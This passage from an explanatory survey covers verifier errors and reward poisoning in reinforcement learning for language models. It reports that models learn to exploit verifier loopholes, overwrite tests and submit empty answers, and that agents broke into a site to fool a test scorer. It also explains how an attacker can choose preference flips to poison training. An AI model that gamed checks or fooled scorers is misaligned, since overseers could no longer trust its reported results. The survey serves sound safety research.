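Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Every word in an answer gets the same advantage.

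Suppose a model writes four answers to an arithmetic problem and only the first is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right answer an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. If the verifier also accepts the second answer by mistake, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. The first two answers then have an advantage of 1 and the last two have −1, so one mistake changes the advantages of all four answers. If the verifier accepts all four, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

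### When a faulty verifier still teaches

A verifier's *false positive rate*, FP, is the probability that it accepts a wrong answer. Its *false negative rate*, FN, is the probability that it rejects a right one. Right answers therefore earn 1 − FN on average and wrong answers earn FP. The difference between the two is

$$J = 1 - \text{FP} - \text{FN}.$$

With an FP of 0.3 and an FN of 0.2, right answers get an average reward of 0.8 and wrong answers 0.3, so J is 0.5. GRPO compares answers with each other, so it favours the right ones and the model improves. With an FP of 0.7 and an FN of 0.4, right answers average 0.6 and wrong answers 0.7, so J is −0.1 and more training makes the model worse. When J is 0, both kinds of answer get the same average reward. One kind will still score higher by chance in a small group, but these differences average out over many prompts.

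Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this argument into an equation. Let *p* be the probability that the model answers a given prompt wrongly. In their simplest version, with one right and one wrong answer, *p* changes at the rate

$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where η is the learning rate and σ(*p*) is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides whether errors shrink or grow. The last two factors make learning slow when the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. If the model never gets a prompt right, it can't improve on it, because the verifier has no right answer to reward.

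As long as J is positive, the equation predicts that errors eventually disappear, just as they would with a perfect verifier, only more slowly. Rad and colleagues estimate that a model trained with a J of 0.5 needs about twice as many steps.

They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems for 1,410 steps. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and a program randomly flipped some of the true test results to produce the desired error rates. The table gives the share of 594 new problems that the model solved at the first attempt, averaged over five runs. Before training, it solved 12.8%.

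| J | FP | FN | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The model improved when J was positive, hardly changed when it was zero and collapsed when it was negative. The noisy runs were still behind the clean one when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues leave open whether they would have caught up.

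Of the two verifiers with a J of 0.3, the one whose only errors were rejecting right answers did better. Rad and colleagues take this as support for their predictions about the last stage of training, but those predictions are the opposite. According to the theory, the remaining errors shrink as 1/*t*² if there are no false negatives and as 1/*t* if there are some. The verifier whose only errors are accepting wrong answers should therefore do better eventually, but these runs never came near that stage.

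The equation does explain the result early in training. At an accuracy of 12.8%, J/σ is 1.56 for the verifier whose only errors are rejecting right answers and 0.68 for the one whose only errors are accepting wrong answers. When a verifier makes no false positives and the model is usually wrong, almost every reward is 0, so the occasional 1 is far above the average. When a verifier accepts 70% of wrong answers, a right answer gets the same reward as most wrong ones. This calculation treats every problem as equally hard, so it is only a rough guide.

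The same calculation doesn't explain the collapse. With a J of −0.1, accuracy should have fallen by about half a point in 1,410 steps, but it fell by more than 12. Rad and colleagues suspect that a failing model writes longer answers. The software cuts these off and scores them 0, which adds false negatives and lowers J further.

### How much random error a model tolerates

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that models often tolerate a lot of random error. In one of these studies, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. When they reversed the rewards for half the questions, which makes J zero on average, the model didn't learn.

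Llama-3.1-8B, a model of about the same size, collapsed with only 30% of the questions reversed, even though J was still 0.4 and the equation therefore predicts slow learning, not collapse. How the errors are spread also matters. In a study by Plesner and colleagues, reversing all the rewards for up to 15% of the prompts lowered performance by less than 2 points, but reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

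A time limit can turn slower learning into a permanent loss, and so can a *KL penalty*, which many developers add to keep the model close to its original version. Rad and colleagues show that with this penalty, the model settles where the reward's pull balances the original model's. A lower J weakens the reward's pull, so the model settles at a lower accuracy and more training doesn't help. Gupta and Joshi use this to explain a study in which random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model.

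### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

All these errors were random in the sense that the wording of an answer did not affect the chance of a mistake. Real verifiers make *systematic* errors, which depend on something the model controls, such as the answer's format or a particular word. A model can learn to avoid a systematic false negative or to cause a systematic false positive.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of error directly. The models had to add and subtract decimals, a task with an exact answer key, so the researchers could track both the reward and the true accuracy. They added one flaw at a time to a perfect verifier.

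One flawed verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with that word and then usually did the sum correctly, but its accuracy levelled off. Once nearly every answer passed, the rewards within each group were equal and gave the model no signal to learn from.

Another verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model wrote a short program and invented its output, which was usually wrong, rather than just inserting the word into its usual working. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy ended at 64.3% with the "Certainly" verifier and 0.6% with the "python" verifier, compared with 85.6% with a perfect verifier.

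Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to what else the model tends to do when it uses the rewarded words. They measure this as the average advantage a perfect verifier would give to answers containing those words. They tested this explanation by training OLMo3-7B, an open model, with many different three-word phrases. Common phrases that tended to appear in wrong answers led to collapse, and common phrases that appeared in right answers led to a plateau. Rare phrases linked to wrong answers mostly disappeared before the model could exploit them.

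The value of J at the start of training does not predict these outcomes. A verifier whose only error is accepting wrong answers that contain an unusual word can begin with a J close to 1 and still ruin the model. Egashira and colleagues also built a verifier that rejected every answer in English, so nearly all right answers failed at first and J was close to 0. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat English words in a way that fooled the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual.

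Even reducing a verifier's errors can make the trained models worse. One verifier accepted any answer within a certain distance of the true value, above or below, and the models' accuracy levelled off. Egashira and colleagues then halved the range so that the verifier accepted near misses on one side only. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models did worse, especially OLMo. This is probably because near misses on both sides are centred on the true value, whereas accepting them on one side trains the model to aim too high or too low.

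A systematic false positive is much like the fixed forged rewards that Xu and colleagues used on simulated robots. The verifier rewards a different task from the intended one, and a competent learner solves that task instead. However, the model has to find the loophole first, and some models don't find it.

### A checker that reads only the end

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) trained a model to replace each digit in a sequence according to a set of rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the correct last two digits and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint always earned the reward. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

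The experiment shows that training can amplify a shortcut, but not that a model will discover one. Moya and colleagues placed the hint in the prompt and also first trained the model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a mixture of answers in which 30% were correct and another 30% used the shortcut.

Whether a model learns to answer correctly or to use shortcuts can depend on the mix of answers it starts with. In a simpler simulation, Moya and colleagues varied the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start. When it was 10%, correctness rose along with the reward. At 30%, correctness rose at first and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. The verifier rewards right answers and shortcuts equally, so shortcuts contribute more to each update when they make up more of the accepted answers. Correctness rises only while the gain from replacing rejected answers is larger than the loss from shortcuts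 replacing right answers.

They also prove that no program can tell from the training log alone whether the accepted answers are correct, however long the log is. If the task really were to get the last two digits right, the same model would write the same answers and receive the same rewards, so the log would be identical. Detecting the problem therefore requires information about correctness from another source.

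### Loopholes in real verifiers

Verifiers that compare an answer with a key mostly produce false negatives. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were right, often because the model had used a different notation. Language models used as judges tend to produce false positives instead. On MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, giving a J of about 0.90. A language model judging the same problems rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, giving a J of about 0.50.

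Some false positives are easy to trigger. Zhao and colleagues found that judges would approve an answer consisting of a single colon, or of a phrase that introduces reasoning without giving any. In one of their training runs, 94% of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:". Li and colleagues saw 5 of 10 runs collapse on mathematics problems, mostly because the model learned to submit an empty answer.

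Models differ in how readily they find such loopholes. Khalifa and colleagues let eight models write code in a setting where they could overwrite the tests. Only two learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned six models on worked examples, 1.2% of which showed the tests being overwritten. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began overwriting the tests within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed.

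An attacker who can change the verifier or the training examples could plant such a loophole deliberately. Researchers have also shown that training with a verifier can give a language model a hidden trigger like those in the game-playing agents.

### Gains from random rewards

If a verifier accepts or rejects each answer at random, J is 0 and the model should learn nothing. Yet when Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, the effect largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of problems, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

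Shao and colleagues think the cause is *clipping*, a part of GRPO that limits how far one update can change the probability of an answer. They argue that under random rewards, clipping reinforces whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, which works well on these problems, so strengthening that tendency raises its score.

Others suspect that the model's training data included the test problems. When researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a set of problems that couldn't have been in the training data, only correct rewards gave stable gains. If the model has memorised the answers, almost any training that makes it answer more confidently may improve its score.

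*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both explanations. It finds that the bias from clipping is too small to teach the model anything, and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve. It reports that its training problems don't appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math, but acknowledges that the model may have seen parts of the MATH data. It argues instead that a strong model gives few wrong answers, so a random reward rarely goes to one.

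The newest study suggests that none of these explanations is complete. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its original training and tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems. Random rewards sometimes helped here too, so memorised test questions can't fully explain the gains.

They also trained two of these versions on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. One version came from the end of the model's general training on web text, and the other from slightly later, after the developers had begun to add more specialised material. When the later version had produced the answers, it gained an average of 13.7 points over 16 runs, and the earlier one gained 2.9. Both were rewarded for the same wrong answers, so the number of wrong answers can't explain the difference.

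In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random text. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs went from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no measurement exceeded 23%. They conclude that random rewards can bring out an ability the model already has but doesn't reliably use, provided the prompt calls for it.

The best runs were not typical. When the stored answers came from the earlier version, the later version's best run rose from 13.5% to 80%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. Identifying the best run also requires knowing the correct answers, and the rewards did not contain that information. The average gains are better evidence, and they are still hard to reconcile with an equation that predicts no systematic change.

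Given this dispute, anyone looking for faulty rewards can't rely on a rising test score to show that the verifier works. In Gupta and Joshi's review, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, where these gains are strongest.

### Correcting for a noisy verifier

If a verifier's error rates are known, the learner can allow for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do this. The *backward correction* replaces each reward *r* with

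$$\hat r = \frac{r - \text{FP}}{1 - \text{FP} - \text{FN}}.$$

With a false positive rate of 0.3 and a false negative rate of 0.2, the correction gives accepted answers a reward of 1.4 and rejected ones −0.6. Right answers pass 80% of the time, so their average reward is 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1, which is their true reward. Wrong answers pass 30% of the time, so their average is 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0, which also matches their true reward.

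The formula divides by J, which is small for a poor verifier, so the corrected rewards become very large. With an FP of 0.5 and an FN of 0.4, the corrected rewards are 5 and −5, and the learner needs many answers to average out the noise.

The *forward correction* avoids the division and needs only the false negative rate, FN. It gives accepted answers a weight of FN and rejected answers a weight of FN − 1. In the first example, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8. Right answers then average 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and wrong answers average 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.7 × 0.8 = −0.5, which is −J. On average, the model learns only by moving away from wrong answers, in the same direction as with true rewards but J times as fast.

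Neither correction would work if the learner applied it before GRPO's usual scoring, because subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation would undo any change that shifts and scales all the rewards together. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values directly in place of the advantages. Egashira and colleagues note that the correction then amounts to a change in the learning rate. This fits the theory, in which random errors with a positive J change the speed of learning but not its direction.

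Cai and colleagues also tested verifier errors that depended on the format of the answer. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3% on six mathematics tests before training. It scored 17.6% after training with the uncorrected verifier, and 31.2% and 31.9% with the backward and forward corrections. J was 0.75 for some formats and 0.35 for others, so under the simple theory the model should have improved even without a correction. The verifier also gave the same verdict each time it checked a given answer, which makes its errors less random than the theory assumes.

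The gains were smaller with a real verifier. Cai and colleagues used a rule-based checker and sent a random sample of the answers it rejected to TinyV, a small language model, to estimate how many were right. The table gives average scores on the same six tests.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language model as judge | Checker with forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 33.7 |
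| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 43.1 |

The correction improved results by between 1.4 and 2.4 points over the plain checker. Every model did worse when trained on the judge's verdicts alone than when trained with the checker, and Llama ended up worse than before training.

Both corrections assume that one error rate describes all wrong answers and another describes all right ones. Zhu and Kang built an answer key from a model's own mistakes, so its errors matched what the model already tended to write. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed on this key even when it used the true error rates. They found no test of either correction against errors that a model can learn to trigger.

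Some true verdicts help more in that case. In the digit task, Moya and colleagues audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and adjusted each update to make wrong answers less likely, without slowing the rise in the acceptance rate. The model ended with 95.2% correct answers, compared with 2.2% without audits and 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer. Egashira and colleagues instead used a perfect verifier for some steps. Using it for one step in ten was enough to prevent a plateau, but preventing the collapse caused by "python" required it for one step in two. In most cases the model kept the habit that the faulty verifier rewarded and learned to combine it with correct working.

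### How flipped comparisons change a reward model

A reward model learns from people's choices between answers rather than from an answer key. An attacker can poison it by *flipping* comparisons, which means recording the rejected answer as the preferred one. The attacker might be a hired rater or someone who can edit the stored data. Companies may also use ratings from the public, as OpenAI did for the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025.

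Developers usually fit the reward model so that the difference between two scores gives the probability of each choice:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose raters compare a short answer with a long one 100 times and choose the short one 70 times. The best-fitting difference in reward is ln(70/30), or 0.85 in favour of the short answer. The language model then trains on these rewards with a KL penalty of strength β. Its best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

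The table shows what happens when an attacker flips only comparisons that the short answer won. The language model starts out equally likely to give either answer, and β is 0.1. The figures are calculated from the two formulas, not taken from an experiment.

| Comparisons flipped | Recorded wins, short to long | Reward difference | Short answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 to 30 | 0.85 | 99.98% |
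| 10 | 60 to 40 | 0.41 | 98.3% |
| 20 | 50 to 50 | 0 | 50% |
| 30 | 40 to 60 | −0.41 | 1.7% |

The first ten flips halve the difference in reward but barely change what the model does. The next twenty reverse its behaviour, because dividing the difference in reward by a small β turns a modest preference into near certainty. A check on the finished model could therefore miss an attack that had almost succeeded.

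Random flips do much less harm than chosen ones, which can reverse the result. If careless raters flip 20 of the 100 comparisons at random, about 14 will be wins for the short answer and 6 for the long one. The recorded score is then about 62 to 38, so the short answer still wins, but by a smaller margin. Random and chosen errors in verifiers differ in the same way.

The reward model scores answers that weren't in its training data, so an attacker doesn't need to flip comparisons for every prompt. Flipping only those that teach the model the general preference the attacker wants can be enough. RankPoison, a 2023 attack, flipped selected comparisons so that a language model learned to write longer answers, which cost more to produce.

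*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, from 2026, deals with training on a fixed set of comparisons. Some methods of this kind skip the reward model and fit the language model to the comparisons directly. The formula for the loss shows why an attacker can plan such an attack in advance. If *m* is the margin by which the model favours the recorded winner, one comparison contributes log(1 + $e^{-m}$) to the loss. Flipping it replaces *m* with −*m*, and

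$$\log(1+e^{m}) = \log(1+e^{-m}) + m.$$

A flip therefore adds exactly *m* to the loss. If the margin is a weighted sum of features of the two answers, the extra push on the weights is the same whatever the model has learned. The attacker can calculate the push from each possible flip before training begins and look for a small set of flips whose pushes add up to the desired change. In a large neural network, the push depends on the current weights, so the calculation is only approximate.

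Methods designed for noisy comparisons may not help against errors that follow a pattern. Gupta and Joshi mention a 2026 study of preference-based learning in which a leading noise-resistant method performed much worse in some settings when the errors depended on features of the options. A method with no special protection often did better.

### Single answers and longer tasks

Most of this evidence concerns single answers. Rad and colleagues treat each prompt as a multi-armed bandit in which the model picks one kind of answer and receives a reward. Its answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. A false reward therefore can't build up over a long horizon, as it can when an agent circles forever to collect a bonus, and it can spread to other prompts only through the model's shared weights. Delay within an answer also matters little, because GRPO gives every word in the answer the same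 credit.

Coding agents work in many steps, editing files, running programs and reacting to the results. Gupta and Joshi searched the literature up to September 2026 and found audits of the verifiers for such multi-step tasks, but no study that trained an agent on the verifiers' errors. In one audit, a program searched for incorrect code changes that would still pass the tests, and found one for 28.5% of the tasks it tried from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. In another, 13 leading models exploited the scoring script in between 0% and 22.3% of tool-use tasks. These audits did not measure how quickly an agent would learn to rely on such loopholes during training.

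The closest evidence from training comes from a different kind of agent. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) studied agents in simulated tasks where the true reward is rare and a model that interprets images and text supplies extra rewards along the way. That model often rewarded states that only resembled success. False positives lowered the agents' final scores more than false negatives did. Rad and colleagues also found false positives more harmful for Python problems at a J of 0.3.

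## Observed cases: corrupted feedback in deployed systems

Researchers who falsify rewards in an experiment know which ones are false, but when a deployed system misbehaves, someone has to work out afterwards whether it learned from rewards at all, what corrupted them, and whether this caused the behaviour. Zhang and colleagues cite the chatbot Tay as a real-world example, though it is unclear whether Tay learned from rewards.

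### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a young American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Some users set out to make it offensive, and it was soon praising Hitler. Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours, reactivated it a week later and quickly withdrew it again. Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and blamed a coordinated attack by a group of users.

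*Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016), which Zhang and colleagues cite for the facts about Tay, studies what Twitter users said about the chatbot. Neff and Nagy state that they do not aim to show how Tay worked internally or explain why it turned antisocial, and they don't mention any reward. According to them, Tay used the technology behind XiaoIce, Microsoft's Chinese chatbot, which stores conversations, searches them and uses them to rank possible answers. They also cite a journalist who found users sharing a feature that made Tay repeat offensive statements, which requires no learning.

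Microsoft published little else about the method. On the day of the launch, Fortune (2016) reported that the company had not specified its AI techniques, beyond mentioning public data and material written by a staff that included improvisational comedians. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (2025) states that Tay added every new conversation to a database and trained itself on it. It cites Neff and Nagy for this, but they describe the stored conversations and not the training. PromptRiskDB, an online catalogue of attacks on AI systems, also states that users skewed Tay's dataset. If these accounts are right, the users poisoned the text Tay imitated rather than its rewards.

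The best technical evidence is indirect. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes conversation as a Markov decision process in which the reward comes from the user's responses and the goal is to maximise the average number of turns in a conversation. But much of the system did not learn from this reward. Some of its rules for choosing between skills were hand-written, and the classifier that decided when to change the subject learned from 50,000 labelled conversations. The network that wrote new replies learned to imitate human ones. By 2018, XiaoIce took 70% of its replies from its own past conversations.

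User feedback still shaped XiaoIce, but through trial and error by the developers, who tested new features on some users and checked whether conversations got longer or more people used the chatbot. Zhou and colleagues described XiaoIce two years after Tay, so their paper doesn't rule out that Tay used rewards somewhere. It does show that a Microsoft chatbot could be "optimised" for user engagement without an agent updating its policy after each reply.

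If a chatbot imitates its users, an attacker can supply the offensive sentence directly. If it learns from rewards, users can only approve or disapprove of what it has already said, so it has to produce something offensive before anyone can reward it. Tay shows that strangers will organise to corrupt a system that learns from them, but it is weak evidence about reward poisoning.

### The GPT-4o update

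The flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 is a much clearer case, because OpenAI has confirmed that the model learned from rewards and has described one of the signals involved. OpenAI began releasing the update to ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

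OpenAI explained the episode briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then at length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025). Its training combines several reward signals, which reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it, among other things. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included fresher training data and changes to the model's memory of users.

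Each change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.6, while users' votes give them 0.5 and 0.9. The total reward then depends on how much the votes count:

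| Weight on users' votes | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.725 | 0.675 |
| 30% | 0.710 | 0.690 |
| 35% | 0.695 | 0.705 |

If two changes each add five percentage points to the weight, a developer who tests them separately will find that the candid answer still scores higher. With both changes, training pushes the model towards flattery. OpenAI has not published the weights it actually used.

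Neither post mentions an attacker, and an attack isn't necessary to explain what happened. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to a flattering answer is truthfully reporting that they liked it. The mistake was giving these ratings too much weight as a measure of answer quality, which led to reward hacking, as with the bicycle that rode in circles.

In its first post, OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. A user can vote seconds after an answer, but the harm from bad advice may appear weeks later and never lead to a vote. The XiaoIce team had noticed a similar problem. A bland reply such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can prolong the current conversation, but people tire of a chatbot that talks like that. Zhou and colleagues therefore averaged conversation length over a long period, typically one to six months.

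### What OpenAI's tests missed

Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations. People also seemed to like it in an *A/B test*, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time and was researching related problems, but it did not require models to be tested for it before release.

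The A/B test was a poor check because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to the reward. OpenAI only hints at this when it says the test lacked the right signals. A model that has learned to win votes will do well in a test that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved. Moya and colleagues' proof about verifiers shows more generally that errors in a reward can't be detected from the reward alone, so someone has to bring in information from another source. Here the expert testers provided that information, but OpenAI overruled them because users' reactions were positive, a decision it later called wrong.

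OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. It also said it was adding tests for flattery to its release process, would give some updates to volunteers first, and would announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In training, it planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight and to explicitly steer the model away from flattery. OpenAI made these commitments within days of the rollback, so they are not evidence that the new process works.

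The behaviour and the rollback are in little doubt, but the cause is less certain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that the votes "likely" amplified the shift. It gave no figures and did not describe training the same model without the votes to see whether the flattery disappeared. The two posts also leave unclear how much of this use of votes was new. In the first, OpenAI describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as a regular part of how it shapes its models, while in the second it calls them an additional reward signal introduced by the update.

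### A reward that favoured goblins

A year later, OpenAI traced another odd habit to a reward and published more of the evidence. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers.

Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, which accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many of these mentions as other responses did. OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin".

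This is an accidental version of the flaw in Egashira and colleagues' "Certainly" and "python" verifiers. But unlike the behaviours that attackers planted with hidden triggers, the habit of mentioning goblins spread beyond the answers that were rewarded for it. OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as goblin mentions rose in those answers, they rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the instructions. One difference is that the attackers trained both with and without the trigger and wanted normal behaviour without it, whereas nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that any reward discouraged goblins elsewhere.

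The habit could also outlive the reward. Developers reuse some of a model's answers as examples for further training, so an answer that was once rewarded too highly can keep reinforcing the habit, much as a forged reward stays in use in a replay buffer. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples it had used for GPT-5.5. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, not to mention them.

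The evidence for the cause is stronger here than for GPT-4o, since OpenAI identified a specific reward and measured how much more highly it scored outputs containing the words. A second training run without that reward is again missing. The drop in mentions of goblins after March can't substitute for that run, because OpenAI attributes the drop to the end of the Nerdy setting, which had produced most of the mentions.

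### False clicks and ratings

Recommender systems that treat clicks as rewards look like an easier target than language models, because anyone can click. Fake clicks and paid-for reviews are familiar kinds of fraud, but most of this fraud would be profitable even if no machine learned from it. A false click on an advertisement can earn money for the website that displays it, and a false five-star review can mislead a shopper who reads it. A false click counts as reward poisoning only if it gets past any filters, enters the data from which a system learns its policy, and changes what the system then shows to other people.

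Fake clicks can promote new items much more easily than established ones. Suppose that a news site shows two articles, which real visitors click 5% and 4% of the time, and favours the one with the higher click rate. After 10,000 displays each, the articles have 500 and 400 clicks, and an attacker needs 106 fake visitors clicking on the second article to put it ahead. After only 100 displays each, two fake visitors are enough.

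Keeping the article ahead takes more fake visitors than getting it there. Once the site favours the article, more real visitors see it, and their behaviour pulls its average back towards 4%. To hold the average above 5%, the attacker must ensure that just over 1% of all the visitors who see the article are fake for as long as the attack lasts. Raising the reward for hitting the wall in the five-cell game also requires continued tampering.

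Published attack papers do not show whether this arithmetic applies to a real shop or advertising system. Rakhsha and colleagues' example of a seller using fake purchases illustrates a threat and is not a reported incident. How often false clicks have changed the policy of a deployed reinforcement learner therefore remains an open question, and it cannot be inferred from how common click fraud is.

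### Rare, undetected or unreported

None of these cases is a confirmed attack on the rewards of a production system. Tay was attacked, but no reward signal is documented for it. The two OpenAI cases involved faulty rewards, with no known attacker. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, is closer to reward hacking than to reward poisoning. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the agents mainly wanted to learn how a test's scorer worked so that they could fool it, and no outsider had falsified their rewards.

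Successful attacks are probably rare. A member of the public controls only their own clicks and votes, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, so a few hundred false votes would hardly affect its general style. They might matter more on an obscure subject where few people vote. Someone who wants to misuse a chatbot or promote a product can also often get results sooner than by waiting for a company to collect the feedback and train a new version.

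But the OpenAI cases also suggest that an attack could go unnoticed. OpenAI's staff took months to find the source of the goblins, even though they had access to the models, rewards and training data, and the word "goblin" is easy to search for. In the GPT-4o case, the model did well on the usual tests, but OpenAI withdrew it within days. In both cases the behaviour was odd enough for users to complain. If an attacker made a chatbot slightly more favourable to one company's products, users would have much less reason to complain.

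Companies may also know of attacks that they have not disclosed, since publishing the details would show other attackers which feedback counts. A company might also be unable to tell a coordinated campaign from a change in its users' tastes. OpenAI does not say in either post about GPT-4o whether it screens votes for manipulation. Without access to a company's records, outsiders can't distinguish a system that nobody has attacked from one whose owner has not found or reported the attack. Confirming an attack would require a log that links the false feedback to the people who sent it, and ideally a second training run without that feedback to show that the system would have behaved differently.

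## Defences: what has been proved and what has been tested

A learner's only evidence about its task is the rewards it receives. Every defence against false rewards therefore adds either an assumption about how the rewards can be wrong or a second source of information about them.

### What rewards alone can reveal

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the highest possible reward. In a two-room version, the true reward in each room is 0 or 1, and the robot reads 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. Those readings are compatible with all four combinations of true rewards.

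| True reward in the kitchen | True reward in the shower | False readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | none |
| 0 | 0 | shower |
| 1 | 1 | kitchen |
| 1 | 0 | both |

If any reading can be false, the robot has no basis for choosing a room. The first and last rows have the same readings, but the shower is the right choice in the first and the wrong one in the last. More experience doesn't help, because the robot will read 0 and 1 on every visit.

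Everitt and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of states. For every task with rewards between 0 and 1, there is a second task in which each true reward *r* becomes 1 − *r* and the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent behaves identically in both tasks, so its true rewards add up to 1 on every step. An agent that does well in one task therefore does badly in the other, and any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

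Suppose the robot knows that at most one reading is false. This rules out the last row. The robot still can't tell what the shower is worth, but going there is never worse than staying in the kitchen.

Corrupted rewards can do more harm in larger tasks. Everitt and colleagues consider *n* states that the agent can move between freely. Most have high true reward, and at most two give false readings. Even an agent that knows about the corruption and tries to maximise the true reward can lose 1 − 1/*n* per step, or 0.9 out of 1 with ten states. This happens when the agent settles on the state with the lowest true reward, while the state with the lowest reading has the highest true reward.

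### A second opinion on the same state

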